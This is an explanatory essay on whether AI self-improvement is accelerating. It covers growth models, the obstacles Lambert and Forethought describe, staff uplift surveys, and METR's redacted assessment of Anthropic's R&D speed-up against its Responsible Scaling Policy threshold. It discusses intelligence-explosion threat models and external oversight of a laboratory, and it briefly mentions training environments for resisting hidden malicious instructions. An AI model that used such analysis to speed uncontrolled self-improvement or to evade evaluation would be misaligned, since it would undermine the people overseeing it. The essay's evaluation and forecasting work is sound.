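The economist Tyler Cowen also based a forecast on shorter intervals, in *Recursive self-improvement from AI models*, published on Marginal Revolution in February 2026. OpenAI had just released a new version of Codex less than two months after the previous one, whereas gaps of six months or even a year had been common. Cowen reasoned that this pace would easily allow four major updates in a year, and that AI would then help shorten the gaps further. By the third update, the next might take only a month, and the latter part of the year could bring six monthly updates. He thought improvement might quickly become five to ten times as fast.

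This forecast is compatible with Ord's result because Cowen's intervals between updates stop shrinking at one month. If each monthly update then adds a similar percentage, progress moves from one exponential to a faster one, as in Ord's middle phase. That would be a huge change but not a singularity.

For a singularity, the intervals between releases would have to keep shrinking, and quickly enough. If they halved each time, from two months to one month to half a month, infinitely many releases would fit into four months. But the intervals could instead shrink to a half of the first, then a third of the first, then a quarter, and so on. After two years the company would have released about 91,000 models and would be releasing another roughly every minute, but it would not be approaching a singularity. The two sequences have the same first two intervals and differ by only five days at the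 third, so a handful of release dates would not be enough to tell them apart.

A more basic problem with release dates is that the gap between releases is not the generation time. A company with three teams, each taking nine months to build a model, can release one every three months without any of them working faster. It can also release several versions of the same underlying model. Measuring the generation time would mean following a particular improvement from the day a model helps find it until the day a successor that contains it starts helping with research. Ord suggests requiring laboratories to report such figures, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

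Cowen himself lists several limits on the pace, including human guidance, legal approval, marketing plans and safety testing. Some of these would delay a release without delaying the loop, since researchers can use a model internally before anyone has planned its marketing. The need for human guidance, however, could set a minimum generation time.

### Two other tests for a recursive loop

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in an epidemic is the number of new infections that each infection causes. Its version for AI is

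R = χa / σ

Here, *a* is how much a small gain in capability would raise research productivity if nothing were lost in the development pipeline, χ is the fraction that survives the pipeline, and σ is how much harder the gain makes further progress. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1, and their effects fade if R is below 1.

Suppose a slightly better model could make research 12 per cent more productive, but a laboratory loses half of that gain because staff can't check the model's work fast enough. If progress also becomes 8 per cent harder, R is 6/8, or 0.75. If the laboratory gets better at checking and keeps 80 per cent of the gain, R rises to 1.2 with the same model. This is why the paper argues that a loop can become self-amplifying without AI reaching any particular level of intelligence.

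The test agrees with the growth model in the simplest case. If one measures capability by the logarithm of S, then a is λ, σ is β, and R equals r as long as nothing is lost in the pipeline. Losing a fifth of each gain would reduce the accelerating laboratory's R from 1.2 to 0.96, and each doubling would then take longer than the one before.

In the paper's basic model, hiring more people or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change R, because the laboratory reaches both its gains and the harder problems sooner. The delay before a gain improves research limits how fast its effect can grow. With an R of 1.5 and a delay of six months, the effect of an extra gain can grow at most 1.5 times every six months, or 2.25 times a year, however much research the laboratory does.

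Laboratories also learn from each other. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.8 on their own, and each gets a further 0.3 from the other's advances, the pair's reproduction number is 1.1. Improvements then grow across the industry, even though neither laboratory could sustain them alone. A study of a single company could miss this effect.

In the paper's simulations, feedback can have large effects even when R never exceeds 1. In one such scenario, superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the most extreme scenario, the time from human-level AI to superintelligence falls from 72 years to less than six months. R then drops back below 1 as opportunities within the existing approach run out, although a new scientific idea could raise R above 1 again. These results illustrate how the model behaves and shouldn't be read as forecasts, because the values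 of the main parameters were chosen to produce different outcomes.

Another test measures how much work an improvement takes. In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) says that a system shows positive *recursive gain* if it helps produce its successor, and the successor can then make a comparable further improvement with less work than the first system would need, or a larger improvement with the same resources. By his definition, recursive self-improvement requires this to happen in one generation after another.

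The word "comparable" makes the test demanding. A new model will often reach an old target more easily, but Sunehag asks whether it can improve on itself by as much as its predecessor could, with less work. If the work comes in whole steps and the first system needs 1,000 of them for an improvement of a fixed size, its successors can reduce that number at most 999 times, so a longer series has to involve larger improvements.

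If work means computation, this test also gives the same answer as r for the growth model's fixed stock of chips. The laboratory with r = 1.2 shows recursive gain because each doubling uses less chip time than the one before, while the laboratory with r = 0.75 doesn't because each doubling uses more.

The answers differ once the laboratory buys more chips. Suppose the slow laboratory, with r = 0.75, doubles its chips every time its efficiency doubles. Its second doubling then takes about 4.5 months, down from six, but uses about one and a half times as much computation. Progress would speed up in calendar time, while Sunehag's test would show that comparable improvements needed more and more computation.

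He argues that something similar can happen across society, as more contributors work in parallel and share their results. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, reported 7.38 billion commits, or saved changes, in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code becomes training data for later models. Progress can accelerate because AI developers draw on far more work, even if each advance takes more effort than the last.

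The result also depends on whether we count human work or machine work. Suppose one improvement takes 1,000 hours of researchers' time and a million chip-hours, and the next takes 400 hours and three million chip-hours. If the laboratory can supply 100 researcher-hours and 500,000 chip-hours a day, and both kinds of work can happen at the same time, the first improvement takes ten days and the second takes six. Sunehag recommends counting the two separately, because a single total would hide the reason for the speed-up.

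### Which quantities have estimates

The relationship between compute and capability has the best data, but the figure of 0.065 index points comes from observing companies that added compute. It applies to better algorithms only if they are interchangeable with more compute. Research by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues discuss, suggests that algorithmic progress has mainly benefited models trained at very large scale. Some of its benefits might therefore disappear if compute stopped growing, which is the situation described in the definition of self-sustaining acceleration.

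The return to research is less certain, because it is a ratio of two rough growth rates. Estimates of how much algorithms improve range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on model size and how much of the training process the estimate covers. The table shows the 15 per cent threshold recalculated for each estimate, again assuming that research effort triples every year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
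|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pretraining, used in the paper's calculation) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all of training) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (all of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, a gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough, and the paper's conclusion would be wrong. But the 9 per cent figure assumes that AI makes researchers four times as productive. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain comes to only about 4 per cent per point, below every threshold in the table. The conclusion that feedback is still too weak therefore looks likely to be right, mainly because the fourfold figure is so generous, but the 15 per cent threshold itself is unreliable.

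The least certain link is the effect of capability on research effort, for which Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence. They suggest calculating it indirectly. Under some simplifying assumptions, it equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by a measure of how much a more capable model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. In older data, that measure is between 0.15 and 0.3. To reach the 15 per cent threshold, a laboratory would have to spend about half of its research budget on running AI researchers if the measure is 0.3, and essentially all of it if the measure is 0.15.

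Laboratories don't publish this share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it could have started from a very low level.

The evidence on the components of the reproduction number is weaker. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* acknowledges that existing evidence does not separately identify the strength of the feedback, the fraction that survives the pipeline, or the rate at which problems get harder. The paper assumes a six-month delay because that seems plausible.

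Even with plenty of data, whether progress appears to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, but exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A measure can even go to infinity without anything dramatic happening. If a system stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, its average time between mistakes on that task becomes infinite, although it may be no better at anything else.

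Ord also shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about what happens later. Self-sustaining acceleration is easier to test, because it concerns whether growth is speeding up at a particular level of technology. But the best available estimate of the return to research is about 1, which is the boundary between speeding up and slowing down in the simple growth model, so modest errors could change the answer.

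Cunningham and colleagues suggest two ways to get better estimates. One is to run experiments that give research teams random amounts of labour and computing. The other is a much cheaper survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.

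## What slows the loop down

A growth model can represent everything that slows research with a single number, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. In a real laboratory, that number covers several obstacles, and money can remove some much faster than others.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on training language models, makes the fullest case that these obstacles will keep the loop from running away. In *Lossy self-improvement*, he agrees that models are becoming central to their own development, and he expects 2026 to feel like a huge step. But he predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight, and that a few years of "lossy" self-improvement won't produce a fast takeoff. He thinks recursive self-improvement, in the sense that leads to an intelligence explosion, needs three things to be true:

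1. The loop is closed, so models can keep improving themselves and producing further models.
2. The loop amplifies itself, so the next models bring bigger improvements than the current ones.
3. The loop keeps running without losing efficiency.

Lambert expects these assumptions to fail because of three sources of friction. AI can automate too narrow a range of research, each agent added in parallel contributes less than the last, and people still decide who gets money and chips.

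The requirement that the loop lose no efficiency is stricter than necessary. In terms of the reproduction number R, a lossy loop can still amplify itself if the part of each gain that survives outweighs the added difficulty. Lambert's conclusion therefore depends on how large the losses are, which he doesn't estimate. The futurist Ramez Naam does estimate the overall shortfall in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. The estimates by Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be about 1.7 times stronger, so estimates of the shortfall differ severalfold even among people who agree that the feedback is too weak.

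### The complexity brake

Lambert also draws on the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that progress towards understanding intelligence makes further progress harder. Allen and Mark Greaves, quoted in the economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, wrote that deeper study of a natural system typically demands more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it because evolution has refined each of its structures individually, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays.

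Allen was arguing against Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he thought human-level AI would need the right software as well as fast hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. The brake applies most directly to understanding the brain. Language model developers have been building from scratch and have made rapid progress without a detailed theory of how brains work.

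The passage Lambert quotes also mentions a study that found patenting rates peaked in the second half of the nineteenth century and then declined. This is weak evidence about AI, since the computer was invented during the decline.

Lambert's own argument for a slowdown is more convincing because it concerns the difficulty of building language models. He says that over 90 per cent of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance. Engineers have to find those last improvements without damaging the model's other abilities, and each new feature gives them more abilities to protect.

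This kind of constraint slowed a similar loop in chip design for decades. Engineers design chips with demanding software, and better chips run that software more efficiently. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the GPT-4 era, points out that this loop never led to runaway progress. Instead, the investment needed to keep up the pace rose drastically. The comparison is imperfect because design software does only part of a chip engineer's job, while AI might eventually do all of an AI researcher's.

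A reader of Kling's post objected that the world seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another replied that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both could be right, since a good theory can make old problems easy and reveal harder ones. Complexity stops acceleration only if it grows faster than the ability to deal with it, and AI may add a lot to that ability. For example, Claude took two hours to trace Anthropic's crashing training jobs to an obscure setting, a problem that was hard because the system was complex.

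### Amdahl's law

Lambert illustrates the limits of parallel agents with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture about how much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster.

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of the work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8, and the other 20 stay the same. The project now takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times faster. If the AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can never be more than five times faster while the other 20 per cent is unchanged. In general, if a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster, the speed-up is

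1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The law implies that each later model speeds up the development loop less than the one before. If the next model does its 80 per cent of the work a hundred times faster instead of ten, the project takes 20.8 days instead of 28, so a model ten times as fast as its predecessor makes the laboratory only about a third faster.

The same formula applies to a researcher who divides work among several agents. Lambert thinks that three or four agents bring a large gain, that only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and that few could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks every day. The table shows the speed-up if agents can perfectly share 80 or 95 per cent of the work.

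| Agents | 80% of the work can be shared | 95% of the work can be shared |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 40 | 4.5 times | 13.6 times |
| 400 | 5.0 times | 19.1 times |
| No limit | 5 times | 20 times |

Going from 40 agents to 400 adds little in either column, but raising the share from 80 to 95 per cent makes a group of 400 almost four times as productive. Real agents would do worse, because some of the 400 would repeat each other's work. Lambert observes that copies of similar models tend to come up with similar solutions.

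*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* applies the same reasoning to a whole laboratory. Automating half of its tasks is loosely equivalent to doubling the number of researchers, and automating 90 per cent to multiplying it by ten. These are the maximum speedups under Amdahl's law, reached only if the automated work takes no time. At 100 per cent the law sets no maximum, but the essay predicts that the supply of chips would become the limit instead, with a workforce perhaps a hundred times larger.

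The best reply to an argument from Amdahl's law is that AI may eventually speed up the slow part too. If AI takes over half of the remaining 20 days of work and does it ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If it then takes over the other half, the project takes 10. Automating the first 80 per cent of the work made the project 3.6 times faster, and automating the last 10 per cent alone nearly doubles its speed. A laboratory might therefore see modest gains for years and then a surge, but only if the last few bottlenecks disappear.

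### Human judgement

Deciding what to try and whether it worked is the work most likely to stay slow. Lambert's example of what agents already do well is autoresearch, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's project in which agents run experiments to lower a model's test loss, a measure of its prediction errors. The agents have a single number to reduce, but a model with a lower loss isn't always more useful. Lambert says the best researchers make many ideas work together while tracking many measures, which he considers a very different skill.

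He has also seen an earlier wave of automation disappoint. AutoML, which searched automatically for better designs and settings for machine-learning models, caused immense excitement while he was a doctoral student from 2017 to 2022, but it never changed his job. He expects language models to do much more than AutoML did, but not to replace top researchers any time soon.

People often guess wrong about which tasks will resist automation. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* suggests that an AI may take a long time to learn to negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers. But it also notes that designing algorithms seemed to be one of the jobs safer from automation until AlphaEvolve began doing it.

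The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI models will succeed at AI research as they have at mathematics. In a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, he describes models going from unreliable four-digit addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. He argues that AI research resembles the mathematics models are best at, where great persistence uncovers easy gains that people have missed.

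Patel's comparison works best for research that takes little computing to test. A model can try a thousand approaches to a proof using only the computing needed to generate them, and a proof checker can reject the failures. Testing a thousand ideas for training a large model might take a thousand training runs, each of which could need a large share of the laboratory's chips, and the results can be ambiguous.

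Lambert also doubts that AI will find the next big idea, though he expects it to make the industry "supercharged at hill climbing." He wonders, for instance, whether it will discover how to build models that keep learning after training. But acceleration may not depend on such discoveries, at least for a while. *From AGI to ASI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in algorithmic efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs. Agents seem best at finding small changes to existing methods.

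### Compute for experiments

An AI system that does research needs chips to run on and more chips to test its ideas. If a laboratory suddenly had a hundred times as many of these systems and no additional hardware, most of them would be waiting for chips.

*From AGI to ASI* estimates that each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment in them grows about 2.5-fold, and algorithms become about three times as efficient. Together, these make effective compute grow about 11-fold a year, which the report rounds down to ten. It calls this figure conservative and cites Eth and Davidson (2025) for a higher one. If investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year by the same calculation.

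Investment might stop growing if research doesn't save enough money to pay for more research. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives the example of a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets. It pays $5 million for research that makes the process 3 per cent more efficient, which saves $300,000 a year. At that rate, the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself, so it can't fund the next round.

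Lambert adds that people control the budget. The improvements that agents make today use less than $1 million of resources a day, and he doubts that a company would give AI models billions of dollars of computing to run experiments entirely on their own. He doesn't think this friction is large, but he thinks it will never go away. It seems likely to weaken if the agents do well, because a company that gets good results from a small budget has good reason to give them a larger one.

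The central dispute is whether more research labour can make up for a lack of chips. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes the two sides. Some experts expect AI to find better algorithms so quickly that software alone compresses several years of progress into one. Others agree that progress would speed up, but think a bottleneck would block the explosive loop. For example, software improvements may depend heavily on compute.

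Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and compute are equally important at the start, and a laboratory then gets 100 times as much labour with the same chips.

| Elasticity of substitution | Speed of research with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|
| Infinite (each can fully replace the other) | 50.5 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
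| 0.5 | 2.0 times |
| 0 (neither can replace the other) | No change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the speed of research. At 1, the speed has no limit, but each doubling of labour raises it by only about 41 per cent. People who assume different elasticities can therefore agree about how capable AI will become and still disagree widely about how much it will speed up research.

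Past growth doesn't show how well extra research labour can make up for having fewer chips, because laboratories added researchers and chips at the same time. A useful experiment would give similar teams the same research problem but different amounts of computing, then measure how much more labour the teams with less computing need to get the same results. The problems would need to have answers that hold at large scale, since a small problem might make chips look less necessary than they are.

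The most obvious way to make up for a shortage of chips is to run smaller experiments. Labs already try ideas on small models first, and very capable AI might be better than people at predicting from those tests how a large model would behave. It might also choose experiments more carefully and waste fewer of them on bugs. But some ideas work differently on large models. For example, Anthropic's agents found a method of supervising stronger models that didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

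Even people who expect an intelligence explosion worry that a fixed supply of computing power could prevent one. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that some algorithmic advances work better in models trained with more compute and data. If computing stopped growing, algorithms might improve only half as fast, which would halve the returns to research, r. A laboratory with an r of 1.2 would then slow down, because its r would fall to 0.6. Only a laboratory that started with an r above 2 would still accelerate. Forethought concedes that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion".

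That concession applies to a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Real companies keep buying more, so progress could stay fast even if the same limit prevented an explosion driven by software alone. The added chips would also make it hard to tell what caused any speed-up. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some critics of METR's study of Anthropic observe that the company's spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

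### Training time

Even a laboratory with plenty of chips has to wait for its main training run. Each update to a model's weights depends on the one before, so engineers can split a run among only so many chips.

Suppose a generation takes nine months, three of which go to the main training run. If AI makes everything else ten times faster, the other six months shrink to about 18 days. The generation then takes about 3.6 months, so the laboratory works two and a half times as fast. Without a shorter training run, it could never work more than three times as fast. Toby Ord's essay for Forethought explains why a minimum generation time also rules out infinite growth.

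The length of a training run is partly the laboratory's choice. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, engineers could train a model as good as last year's in about a third of the time. Developers have generally used better algorithms to build better models instead. According to *From AGI to ASI*, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade, even as algorithms became more efficient. If faster generations became more valuable than larger models, a laboratory could train smaller models more often, though each would probably be less capable than one trained for longer.

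Developers can also improve a finished model through post-training or better scaffolding, which takes less time than training a new one from scratch. These methods stop helping once they reach the limits of the existing model.

### Data

Today's models learn from far more examples than people need. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* contrasts a teenager, who can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more practice.

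Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, thinks unrecorded knowledge will slow an intelligence explosion from the start. AI research includes skills such as designing experiments, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computing clusters, and much of what people know about doing these things exists only in their heads. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the chip manufacturer, wearing a camera and narrating their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings would take months, and the first attempt at using them wouldn't work. He thinks small delays like these could stretch the takeoff by several years.

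Companies that make training data already face a shortage of experts. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds practice environments for AI models, including some where they learn to resist malicious instructions hidden in text. Designing these tasks takes people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and the number available to hire is limited. McIntyre told Transformer that anyone who tries to go too fast will "just produce slop".

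Forethought divides the data problem into quantity, quality and coverage, meaning whether the data includes the necessary skills at all. Quantity seems the least serious for a laboratory trying to improve its algorithms, because researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments, and part of improving an algorithm is getting it to learn more from less data.

Improving the quality of training data is harder. Developers can currently do it by hiring experts or by having models rebuild software that people wrote. Once models are better than the best people, there will be no better examples to learn from, so the models would have to create them by thinking for longer or by inventing harder problems with answers they can check. Forethought expects this to slow progress but not stop it, partly because people already build training environments that produce better-than-human results.

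A lack of training data becomes a problem when AI invents new methods. Models can work with the transformer, the design behind current language models, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. If a model invented a replacement, no such material would exist for it. Writing a paper about the new design wouldn't help much, since today's models learn poorly from a few examples. An AI that matched human researchers on existing methods might therefore fall behind them again on methods it invented. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax", which AI could overcome by generating millions of examples of the new method in use or by becoming better at learning from a few.

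Forethought would be surprised if these data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. But it also thinks a shortage of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, which is close to Reed's position. The two disagree most about what happens after that automation. Reed expects a highly capable automated researcher to be particularly weak at finding new paradigms, while Forethought expects it to find methods that need much less data.

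### When a brake stops acceleration

Forethought's most general reply is that an obstacle can make every step slower without changing whether each step is faster than the last. If successive doublings of efficiency would have taken 6, 5.6 and 5.2 months, and a shortage of good data makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take 9, 8.4 and 7.8 months, so progress still accelerates.

This works only if the handicap stays about the same size. If it instead starts at zero and grows by 10 percentage points with each doubling, the same three steps take 6, 6.2 and 6.3 months, so progress slows slightly instead of accelerating. Forethought expects a constant handicap because every new method starts without a large body of human writing about it, so each is about as hard to learn as the last. That is plausible for data but less so for complexity, because Lambert expects each generation of models to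 be more complicated to build than the one before.

Work that AI can't speed up also limits progress more over time, even if the amount of it stays the same. In the 100-day project, the 20 days of unchanged work start as a fifth of the total. They make up 71 per cent of it once AI makes the rest ten times faster, and 96 per cent once AI makes it a hundred times faster. At that point, a better model barely shortens the project unless it can take over some of the work in those 20 days.

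## Is the loop speeding up? The measurements

AI can make a laboratory's staff work much faster without making the laboratory's models improve much faster, if there is part of the work it can't speed up. It therefore helps to distinguish three quantities. *Uplift* is how much faster a person works with AI than without it. A laboratory's *rate of progress* is how quickly its models get better, for example in points a year on a capability index. *Acceleration* is a change in that rate.

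Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points a year, and a new model then makes every researcher four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that a fourfold speed-up in labour would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. At that rate, the laboratory would gain about 17.5 points a year for as long as its researchers stayed four times as productive. Progress would not accelerate further in the second year, although staff surveyed then would still correctly report a fourfold uplift. If each fourfold increase in productivity made progress 1.75 times as fast, raising the pace by a further 75 per cent would take a sixteenfold uplift over the original productivity.

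### What staff report about themselves

Anthropic's staff have reported growing gains. LessWrong contributor wunan cites a survey in the system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.5. Heavy users in that survey reported a median uplift of 2x. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported an average of about 12x in informal Slack polls, double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

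The last column of the table converts these answers into an overall speed of AI progress. The conversion extends Redwood's single figure, on the assumption that every doubling of labour makes progress about 32 per cent faster.

| Model in use | Who answered | Reported uplift | Implied speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Heavy users | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| Mythos Preview | 130 research staff | 4 times | 1.75 times |
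| Mythos 5 | Staff using the model | About 6 times | 2.1 times |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff using the model | About 12 times | 2.7 times |

The answers come from different groups, so the rise from 2 to 12 isn't a reliable trend. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the Slack polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's.

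People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 per cent longer to complete their tasks when allowed to use AI tools, yet they believed the tools were making them faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is better evidence about the reliability of self-reports than about the effect of today's tools.

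Even when people answer a survey accurately, the results depend on what it asks. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked mainly how much more value they created with AI, which can differ from how much faster they worked. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand. That is a speed-up of about 40 times, but the dashboard may have been worth only an hour of work.

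Thomas Kwa of METR used the eightfold growth in the code each Anthropic engineer merges instead of self-reports. Kwa (2026) argues that under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. In one common model, a researcher who always spends half their time on code and writes eight times as much of it gets about 2.8 times as much done. If code takes a third of their time, the gain is twofold.

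A reader replied to Kwa that people might now test more product ideas without finding good ones much more often, in which case most of the additional code would not increase output. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on a laboratory's rate of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job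 offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The conclusion applies to "well-specified tasks", which a program or a language model can grade, and METR is unsure how well it holds for messier work.

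The main measurement behind the conclusion uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes the newest models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the trend.

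METR also tried other reasonable ways of analysing the data, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. This range matters more than the confidence interval, which allows for chance but not for the choice of method. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 put the trend before Mythos at about 13.6 index points a year. A 1.1-fold acceleration would raise that to about 15 points a year, which hardly counts as an acceleration, while 1.9 would raise it to 26 and 2.9 to 39.

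When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how good its models were, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is a poor estimate for Anthropic.

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It reached this figure by judgement, since no comparable laboratory did the same research without AI. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Staff told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assisting researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

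The result surprised some close observers. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi. METR had reasoned that because research gets harder and depends on growing compute, a marked acceleration would probably need remarkable growth in some other input. AI labour is an obvious candidate, which makes the attribution more plausible but doesn't confirm the 80 per cent figure.

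### Compute and bottlenecks

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute certainly grew, but steady growth explains only why the models kept improving at the old rate, not why they began improving faster.

If Anthropic's index gains the same 0.065 points per 1 per cent of extra compute as Epoch's, fourfold annual growth in compute would have contributed about nine points a year. On that rough assumption, raising the total from 13.6 points a year to 26 through compute alone would have required compute to grow about 26-fold a year. METR saw figures for training compute in many parts of Anthropic's work and would probably have noticed such a large change.

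The finding doesn't rule out compute as a cause. Chips also run small experiments and the AI agents themselves, and more of either could speed up progress without appearing in the training figures.

METR also looked for obstacles that might stop progress over the next twelve months. It found no evidence of significant ones in algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data, and concluded there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its understanding of these obstacles changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in the result. Some obstacles might also take much longer than a year to appear. If ideas get harder to find as models improve, for example, a laboratory could pass this check every year while its progress gradually slowed.

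### What readers cannot check

Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The missing parts include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers can see METR's estimate of the acceleration in benchmark scores, but not most of the evidence that would help them judge the 80 per cent figure or the claim about bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

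Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the argument, because METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions, which is a reason to want other groups to see the same data.

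Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. On 5 November he promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including how the company measured up to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. That analysis would have to include some of the measures Anthropic withheld in November to settle more than METR's did.

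### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which amounts to a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Because of this threshold, the difference between a 1.7-fold and a 2-fold speedup matters to Anthropic in a way it would not to an economist.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the danger from models automating research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but not with the argument, which did not account for the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR also found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse.

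Benzinga (2026) reports that by August Anthropic was describing its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without it. Anthropic had become less confident in that assessment because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements.

The private version of the August report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. In the private version, Anthropic also said it was plausible that it had exceeded two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

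METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further in November, saying that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

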